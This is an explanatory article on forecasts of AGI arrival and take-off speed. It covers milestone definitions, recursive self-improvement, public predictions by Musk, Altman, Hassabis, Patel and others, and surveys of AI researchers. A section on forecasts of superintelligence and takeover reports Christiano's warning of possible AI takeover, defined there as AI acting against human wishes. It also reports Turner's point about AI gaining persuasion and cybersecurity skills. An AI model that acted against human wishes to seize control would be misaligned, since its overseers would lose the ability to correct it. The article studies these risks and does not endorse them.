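# Forecasts of AGI within a year and of how fast an intelligence explosion would follow

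## What the forecasts measure and where they start counting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. The take-off is the period between a stated human-level milestone and superintelligence, and forecasters call its length the take-off time. Some forecasters expect AGI within twelve months, and some expect the take-off to last months or a few years.

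The arrival of AGI is forecast as a date and the take-off time as a duration, and a person can hold almost any combination of the two. Someone might expect AGI next year followed by thirty years of slow gains, or AGI in 2045 followed by superintelligence a few weeks later. Rising test scores are evidence mainly about the date, since the take-off time depends mostly on how AI research changes once AI does the research.

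In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that much of today's disagreement about AI risk is about take-off speed. She suspects that many people who aren't especially worried about a catastrophe now expect AGI soon but think it will change the world very slowly. She adds that forecasters with the very shortest timelines, a year or two, tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind. A milder AGI is further from superintelligence, so a loose definition can produce both an early date and a long take-off.

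The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has mostly given up on the term "AGI" for this reason. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "AGI" only as a vague label for a set of more exact milestones. The same post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that shows how much the wording matters. Their median year was 2047 for machines that can do every task better than people without help, but 2116 for machines that can take over every job, a gap of 69 years between milestones that a casual reader would take for nearly the same event.

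### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea behind a fast take-off in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Most writers cite a later version, from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which they usually date to 1965. That essay defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

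Good's argument gives no timescale, because its premises leave open how much better each machine is than the last and how long each one takes to build. If every new machine brought half the gain of its predecessor, the chain would never end, yet the total gain would never exceed twice the first step. Much of the later literature on take-off is an attempt to estimate these quantities.

Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The word "self" is used loosely, because the better AI can be a new system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and includes both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists three ways to drive the loop. AI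 can write better code and designs, including chip designs, it can improve the data that its successors learn from, or many AI agents can divide the work and specialise.

The loop is recursive because an improvement feeds into the ability to make further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing this from gains in task performance. For example, an AI closes the loop if it makes its successor better at choosing training experiments, but not if the successor is only better at drafting contracts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a growing share of AI in research work does not on its own demonstrate a sustained loop, which applies to a good deal of company data.

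An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating for some time. Some authors define it by its result instead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. The two definitions usually cover the same events, but not always. If AI made research twelve times faster and the pace then stayed there, a year's worth of advances would arrive every month. That would meet the second definition but not the first, because progress would stop accelerating after the initial jump.

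The loop also has no exact starting time. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which the loop has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly uninvolved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. Measuring a take-off requires choosing such a point, and forecasters have chosen different ones.

### Where the count starts and where it stops

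The oldest starting point is human-level machine intelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined take-off speed by the time from there to superintelligence, and Cotra calls this the classic definition. This starting point is the hardest to apply, because AI does not reach human level at every task at the same time.

Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures an earlier interval, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run all the copies required, a stricter condition than one AI being able to do each task. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly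 arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars could meet a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He chose this interval because he thinks there is more disagreement about how long it will take to get from AI that is below human level but hugely important to AI at human level.

Davidson's take-off therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. His best guess for the length of that take-off is three years. He discusses the time from AGI to superintelligence separately, and much more briefly, and his best guess for it is under a year. If both intervals were called "take-off", he would seem to contradict himself.

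The AI Futures Project starts counting from a milestone inside an AI company, the automated coder, which is an AI that can replace the company's entire programming staff. An AI meets this standard if a present-day company using it, with no human programmers, would work as fast as the same company with human programmers and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the company's computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the milestone as the point where the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's earlier forecasts started from a "superhuman coder", which had to match a staff of programmers all as good as the company's best, each sped up thirty times and copied thirty times. That is a far higher bar, so comparing the group's older and newer take-off times requires care.

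The next milestone after coding is full automation of AI research. The group calls an AI that achieves this a superhuman AI researcher. It must qualify as an automated coder and also have "research taste", which is skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Its taste must equal that of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. The term "superhuman" is slightly too strong, since matching the best human is enough.

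AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks comes later still. The group calls this top-human-expert-dominating AI. The test is whether the AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. The group forecasts this milestone separately from the superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for top-expert AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

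The end of the count is no more settled. For the AI Futures Project, the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group spells out the arithmetic for a narrower case, a superintelligent AI researcher, in standard deviations of human skill:

$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

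If the best researcher at a company were three standard deviations above the median one, the AI would have to be six above the best. The rule is clear, but probably no one could check whether an AI met it, because no human population contains people that far above the median.

Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. Others have used gross world product. Outsiders can observe such measures, but they can lag badly behind AI's cognitive abilities. On the fast view Cotra describes, software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months while physical technology barely changes, so a take-off in cognitive ability could be over before one in technology had properly started.

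Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by a timeline, including AI taking over AI research, some impact in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He writes of a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, but he uses the word to include systems that can fully automate AI research. The AI Futures Project treats such systems as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, and forecasts often start counting from that milestone.

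### One invented history, counted three ways

Suppose an AI company gets an automated coder in January 2028 and fully automates its research in October 2028. Its AI matches top experts in every field in January 2029 and becomes superintelligent in July 2029.

| Start of the count | Date | Take-off time to July 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2028 | 18 months |
| Full automation of AI research | October 2028 | 9 months |
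| Top-expert level in every field | January 2029 | 6 months |

Every row describes the same history. Three forecasters who predicted all of these events correctly would still publish take-off times that differ by a factor of three.

Choosing a later milestone for AGI shortens the take-off, but it also moves the date of AGI back. If the same three forecasters spoke in January 2027, one who counted the automated coder as AGI would put AGI 12 months away and expect the take-off to last 18 months. The figures would be 21 and 9 months for one who required full research automation, and 24 and 6 for one who required top-expert level. Each pair adds up to 30 months, the time to superintelligence. This illustrates Cotra's point, since the forecaster with the earliest AGI date has the slowest take-off even though all three expect the same events at the same times. Comparing forecasts by the date of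 superintelligence avoids part of this problem, provided that the forecasters mean the same thing by superintelligence.

Davidson's count would start when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work, a date the table does not give, and would stop around January 2029. It might stop a little earlier, because he requires AI only to match a human professional, or later, because he also requires enough computing power to replace everyone at once.

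### Unified systems and distributed improvement

All these milestones describe what AI can do, but not how an improvement spreads to the rest of the world's AI. A unified system is one AI, or many copies run by one project, in which every improvement is immediately available to the whole system. Distributed improvement is progress by many separate systems, firms and people who share, sell, copy or withhold their results.

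The simplest case of a unified system is a single program that revises itself, so its improvements don't have to be passed to another program.

Many copies of one AI model inside a company come close to this. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a company can run thousands of copies of it, then replace them all when it has trained a better version. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists among the advantages of digital minds that people could duplicate them at will and that the copies could share goals and, in some designs, memories. The copies can be more or less unified, though, because what one works out in the middle of a task stays with that copy until it reaches a shared memory or the next round of training. A company whose copies pool their findings every hour is more unified than one that waits months for a new model, even if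 both run identical files.

In the distributed case, the improvement happens across a whole industry. A useful trick found at one firm reaches another through a published paper, a sale, a new employee or a theft, or else the second firm has to find it again. The industry can still improve itself recursively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says the self-improvement loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, with no single AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which has a section on "local versus distributed" intelligence explosions.

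Neither AGI nor superintelligence has to be a single system. Davidson accepts that AGI could be many narrow AIs working together, and thinks his model fits that reading better. Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence" means a system of "a large number of smaller intellects" whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system, according to the EA Forum's entry on the term. The members of such a collective might share everything they learn, or they might trade with each other and keep secrets.

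None of the take-off estimates in the sources consulted starts counting when a system becomes unified. That would be an awkward starting point, because a company that runs many copies of one model already has a loosely unified system, in the sense above, long before its AI can do research unaided. If unity speeds up self-improvement because rivals don't have to rediscover each other's results, the interesting moment is when a unified system takes over its own research.

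Of the usual starting points, full automation of AI research comes closest to that. The AI Futures Project defines it for a single company's project, which from then on no longer needs human researchers to choose or interpret experiments. The automated coder is also defined for a single project, but people there still decide what to try, so improvements depend on their thinking and meetings. Top-expert level mainly measures breadth, and an AI can improve AI quickly without being an excellent tax lawyer. Bostrom's book has a related marker, the "crossover", after which most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself.

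The fit is imperfect because full research automation and the crossover both concern who does the work and don't specify how freely results are shared. A company could automate all its research with AI teams that keep separate records and repeat each other's experiments. In the invented history above, the nine months from October 2028 cover only one company. If a rival automated its own research that December, two more or less unified systems would be improving at the same time within a distributed industry.

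## Predictions that AGI is a year away, and their record

People who say in public that AGI is about a year away seldom name a milestone as exact as the automated coder. They may know a great deal, but they usually present no model or data set, so listeners have to take their judgement on trust. Listeners can check the prediction later only if the speaker said what would count as AGI.

### Elon Musk's forecasts since 2024

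In an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund on 8 April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, said of AGI, "I think it's probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). He defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human", which is closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI. Morris's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024) quotes a more exact guess from the same interview, "around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025.

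Both dates have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the 2025 forecast as missed. Musk in effect conceded the miss in January 2026. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, and "no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026).

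Musk changed his predicted date again on 31 August 2026, when he wrote on X that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, as Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported Musk's forecast as AI surpassing people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

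Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI forecasts, compares Musk's 2024 and August 2026 statements in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). He concludes that Musk made the same prediction twice and quietly changed the year from 2025 to 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply. Calling the predictions the same is a little unfair, since the newer one covers every digital task and leaves out physical work. But the dates support Marcus, since the deadline moved by 24 months in the almost 29 months between the statements.

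In September an X user asked Musk how close Grok 4.8, a forthcoming xAI model, would be to AGI. He answered that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). By 10 November xAI had released neither Grok 4.8 nor Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk ranked Grok 4.8 below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months".

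Twelve days later Musk announced that superintelligence had already arrived. He was replying to a post about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher who had just said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and gave no evidence. His claim would mean that superintelligence had arrived before AGI, unless he had meant in September only that Grok 5 would be his own company's AGI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is partly a physical skill, so it is an imperfect test of intellectual ability, but LeCun's example shows how uneven the abilities of current AI remain.

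### Claims from Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On an earnings call in August 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that for many tasks the industry could say it had achieved AGI, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). "Many tasks" is a much weaker standard than almost all tasks, and AI arguably met it years ago. Huang added that the industry hasn't agreed on what intelligence is, which makes his claim hard to refute and not very informative.

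He also had a test result to point to. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal, and Nvidia's agent system, AVO, had scored 100%. AVO ran on Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% without it. Nvidia didn't change the model, but added a lasting memory and a supervisor program that pushed the agent to try a new strategy whenever it was repeating itself without making progress. François Chollet, who created the test, objected within hours that Nvidia had completed only the public demonstration games. The two scores therefore come from different sets of games, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the added software helped.

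OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in an interview earlier in 2026 that the debate over how far text models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI". Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, also quotes him as having "line of sight" to much better models that year. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated in August that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) notes that this is an internal estimate and that no scale exists for measuring it. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't give a date for AGI, because the remaining 20% could take longer than all the progress so far.

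OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), which TIME published on 26 August, that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. OpenAI officially defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman instead described a model that could invent new things in a way that matters, which he regards as especially close to AGI. He hoped that Astra, the model OpenAI was then developing, would be the company's first to do so. A system could meet Altman's test by proving theorems and still be unable to do most paid jobs.

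Altman's wording also makes him the judge, because OpenAI only has to have a system he considers AGI, not release it. At the start of December, four weeks before the deadline, he had not announced one in his latest public statements. OpenAI marked ChatGPT's fourth birthday on 30 November with an essay, credited to Altman, Brockman and the company, that proposes limits on how far superintelligence may outrun people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes the essay at some length and mentions no claim to have reached AGI. The next day Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he predicted further acceleration in 2027, but does not report him declaring AGI.

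Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also sees unreleased models, and he expects AGI later than Altman does. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he said around 2030 or possibly sooner. In October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". In April he had named several unsolved problems, including AI that keeps learning from new experience, better memory and more reliable reasoning. Altman and Hassabis may differ mainly over what AGI is, but if they mean the same thing by it, at least one of them is drawing the wrong conclusion from what he has seen at his company.

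### Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people were soon arguing about whether it was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published Astra's results that month in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Marcus disputed that it was.

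Marcus had set out his standards the day before Astra's release. He wrote that smart people can usually avoid making things up, while AI still struggles to, and that the best people can write prize-worthy novels. At the end of 2024 he had put ten sample challenges to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Ordinary people could solve some of them, and only exceptional people could solve others. Marcus, judging the challenges he had set himself and writing before Astra was out, thought AI had still solved roughly none of them.

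Whether a model counts as AGI therefore depends on whose standard is used. Astra easily meets Huang's standard of many tasks and arguably meets Altman's test of invention, at least in mathematics. Showing that it meets OpenAI's official definition would take much more evidence, because most economically valuable work includes long, messy jobs that no games benchmark covers. Marcus's standard is even stricter in some ways, since it includes writing a prize-worthy novel, which most people couldn't do.

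Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports remarks made in January 2026 by Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI. He said that the term "AGI" made sense when it was a distant prospect and AI systems only played chess or Go, but that it means less now that systems are already fairly general. A company under pressure to deliver can loosen the definition until its product qualifies, and a critic can add requirements whenever AI meets the old ones. Forecasters can later show that their forecast came true only if they fixed the test in advance, and neither Altman nor Huang did that.

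### Forecasts of superintelligence and takeover

In the autumn of 2026 several people forecast superintelligence rather than AGI. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a conference in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. NDTV reports that he called AI's abilities "spiky" and said AI was already "in many ways" superintelligent in mathematics but could still fall short on common sense. Turner cares less about scores on individual tasks than about whether an AI acquires the mix of skills it would need to act strategically on its own, such as persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity.

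The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI as good as the best humans at AI research was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field to follow soon after, by 2030 but "plausibly as early as next year". Patel calls this superintelligence, but the AI Futures Project would call it top-expert AI and reserves "superintelligence" for something more capable.

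His evidence is partly a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and partly AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He says that about a month before he wrote, AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics.

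The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proof, but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that progress has been lopsided but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so they value one good new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want any recipe that makes training more efficient, even if no one can explain why it works. Patient search through well-defined problems could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

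The analogy is weakest on the resources needed to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas researchers may need a large, expensive experiment to tell whether a new training method works. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, Patel's argument mostly holds. Otherwise, AI researchers could produce promising ideas much faster than anyone could test them.

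Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), gave the most alarming of the November forecasts. He told Patel that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause in development until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz, who summarises the forecast, agrees with the direction of the November revisions but worries that some people now see full superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. He thinks it is realistic, though unlikely, that humans will effectively lose control during 2027.

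A takeover differs from the arrival of AGI or superintelligence. It requires AI that acts against human wishes and has both the ability and the access to succeed. An AI with Turner's three skills might take over while still being poor at many other things, in which case takeover would come before superintelligence. Superintelligence could also arrive under good control and never take over. A forecast of "potential" takeover within a year is also a weaker claim than a forecast that takeover will probably happen by then, so if 2027 ends without one, that will not by itself show that Christiano's assessment of the risk was wrong.

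| Speaker and date | What the forecast is about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025 to April 2026 |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman AI at everything digital | By the end of 2027 |
| Altman, August 2026 | A system he considers AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
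| Turner, October 2026 | Superintelligence | About October 2027 to April 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | 2027 to 2030 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Potential AI takeover | About May to November 2027 |

Only the 2024 forecast has passed its deadline. References to the "track record" of these predictions are mostly about Musk, or about looser and older claims by other people.

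### What this kind of testimony is worth

Company leaders see models months before outsiders do, and they know what their researchers are trying and what it costs. When Altman made his August forecast, he had access to Astra and the public did not. TIME's reporter saw a demonstration in which 16 AI agents split up a research-level math problem and assembled a possible proof.

There is some evidence that this knowledge helps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and they did so only slightly. Todd had a stake in the result, because critics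 had accused him of believing company hype in his article on AGI by 2030, but he also scored his own forecasts and found them too low.

Financial motives make these forecasts weaker evidence. 新智元's account of Altman's forecast argues that he needs to invoke AGI before OpenAI's planned stock-market listing in 2027, with a more valuable and profitable rival likely to list first. Marcus complains that Musk's errors always favor his companies' share prices, and that most reporters repeat his predictions without mentioning his record. Motives other than money can have the same effect. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Christiano wants a pause, and an early date strengthens the case for one. Listeners should therefore expect early dates from these speakers even when the evidence is thin, though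 these motives don't make a forecast false.

Speakers also like to recall their hits, while critics collect misses. AI Forecast Ledger counted one hit and four misses among the five predictions it had settled by August 2026. The misses included Musk's 2025 forecast and Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site's full list of twelve predictions is a small sample, and it deliberately picks the loudest, which are likely to be bolder than average.

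The site's grading also depends heavily on the choice of test. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice about training but doesn't settle his technical claim that AI would read scans better than radiologists.

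The only prediction on the site that came true was about the mathematical olympiad. Yudkowsky bet that AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Christiano, who now warns of a possible takeover within a year, bet that it wouldn't. Christiano's loss shows that he doesn't always expect AI to arrive early, though it doesn't prove that he is right this time.

### Whether past misses are a reason to dismiss the present claims

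A forecaster's record should affect how much anyone learns from the next forecast, and Bayes' rule shows how. Before hearing a prediction, a listener has some odds that AGI is near. Afterwards the odds should be

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{speaker says "soon"} \mid \text{AGI is near})}{P(\text{speaker says "soon"} \mid \text{AGI is far off})}$$

Someone who says "soon" every year, whatever the evidence, has a ratio of one, so a listener who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near should still think so. Suppose another speaker would say "soon" nine times in ten if AGI were near and three times in ten if it were far off. The ratio is then three, which raises the listener's odds from 1:4 to 3:4 and the probability to about 43%. These numbers are invented, but the two cases resemble Musk and Patel. Since 2024, Musk has kept predicting that AI smarter than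 people is one or two years away. Patel's view can change, as it did recently.

A long run of misses can therefore justify ignoring a forecaster, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away, since someone who always says "soon" would have said it whether AGI was near or far. We should also expect some wrong predictions before AGI does arrive. If it came in 2027, people who had predicted it for 2025 would still have been wrong.

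GPT-5, which Altman had promoted as an expert with a doctorate in every subject, disappointed many users when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, declared the doomsayers' predictions wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that events had in effect disproved the idea of imminent AGI. Some forecasters also became more cautious. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates back by about three years, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In 2026, however, AI progressed faster than almost everyone in Todd's comparison had expected. Nobody has shown that AGI was imminent in 2025, but the advisers were too confident in treating one disappointing product as proof that it wasn't.

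Todd suggests adjusting company leaders' forecasts rather than dismissing them. Anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done pretty well, which amounts to multiplying their waiting times by between one and three. Altman's forecast had about four months left when TIME published it, so the rule gives a range from the end of 2026 to late August 2027. Musk's August forecast would stretch from the end of 2027 to August 2030, and even his 2024 forecast would have until about the spring of 2029. This stretches the rule, because Todd derived it from 18 months of forecasts and nobody knows whether it holds for AGI, which is a vague target. It does suggest that when an honest insider predicts something "within a year", it may often take up to three years.

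Mowshowitz goes further and says that past predictive failures are not what matters. That is true of the technology, whose progress doesn't depend on what Musk said in 2024. But the failures do matter to a listener who can't check the evidence and has little to go on except the speaker's record and motives.

The November forecasts deserve more weight than Musk's for this reason. Patel had recently held a much slower view, and Christiano had once lost a bet by expecting too little progress. But the November forecasts are not independent of each other. METR's study of Anthropic set off much of the rethinking that month, the AI Futures Project revised its dates in response to it, and Patel cites it near the start of his essay. Mowshowitz asks what people had expected such a study to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Several people changing their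 minds over the same study is much weaker evidence than several separate confirmations, and if METR's measurements turned out to be misleading, much of the November shift would lose its support.

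## Surveys and forecasting panels on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence

A survey collects many people's answers to the same question, so its result doesn't depend on one person's track record or motives. In most surveys of AI researchers, respondents estimate when human-level AI will arrive. In a few, they also predict what would happen next, usually by assuming that human-level AI exists and estimating the chance of superintelligence within 2 years and within 30 years.

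### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about the gap between AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person and AI that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. They explain in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2014) that they wanted to know how opinion was distributed, because some people feared superintelligence within decades and others thought it was science fiction.

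The PT-AI conference website lists the results from 170 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of superintelligence was 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within 30 years, while the means were 19% and 62%. The two-year mean is above the median because a minority expected a very fast take-off, and the 30-year mean is below it because another minority doubted that superintelligence would come even by then.

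The answers also varied by group. People from conferences on AGI gave medians of 15% and 90%, while respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave 5% and 50%. AGI conferences presumably attract people who already take the idea seriously, which may partly explain the higher numbers. All these answers predate the language models behind today's forecasts, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

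### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results. In 2022, 738 researchers took part, 17% of those contacted. In 2023, the team contacted authors from six venues instead of two and offered each person $50. That year 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

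These surveys start from "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom set a much lower bar, which doesn't require machines to do every task or to be cheaper.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording of three questions on an intelligence explosion, each of which went to a different group of about 300 people. One group read an argument that begins with AI systems doing nearly all research and development. Better AI then speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The survey asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

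| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median answer was therefore "about even chance", as it had been in 2022. Only 29% thought the argument was clearly more likely to be right than wrong, but it was hardly a fringe view. The word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, because someone can agree that a loop could speed up progress tenfold without expecting it to.

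Another group estimated the chance that the pace of global technological improvement would increase dramatically, for example tenfold, after high-level machine intelligence. Their median estimates were 20% within 2 years and 80% within 30 years. The remaining group estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", with medians of 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30 years.

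| Survey | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

Nobody had to name a take-off time, but the 2023 answers imply a rough one. Suppose superintelligence had the same chance $h$ of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived. The chance that it had arrived within $t$ years would be

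$$P(t) = 1 - (1-h)^t$$

A 60% chance over 30 years makes $h$ about 3%, and $P(t)$ then reaches 50% after about 23 years. The same $h$ gives only a 6% chance in the first two years. Respondents said 10%, so they considered an early arrival somewhat more likely than this simple model implies. A curve through both medians reaches 50% after roughly 20 years. That is a very slow take-off by the standards of the AI Futures Project or Patel, especially since it starts from AI that already beats people at everything.

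The median forecast may even be implausibly slow. The survey counted AI as "vastly better" if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median respondent therefore left a 40% chance that machines would still be neither vastly more capable nor vastly cheaper than people 30 years after becoming better and cheaper at every task. Computing has become enormously cheaper over every 30-year period since the first electronic computers, so some respondents may have overlooked the clause about cost.

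The researchers also considered a tenfold speed-up in technology within two years twice as likely as vastly superhuman AI. The fast view Cotra describes has the two in the opposite order. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility.

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within two years of it stayed at 10%. That estimate may not be very considered, though. People naturally say 10% for something that seems unlikely but possible, and Müller and Bostrom got the same median with quite different definitions.

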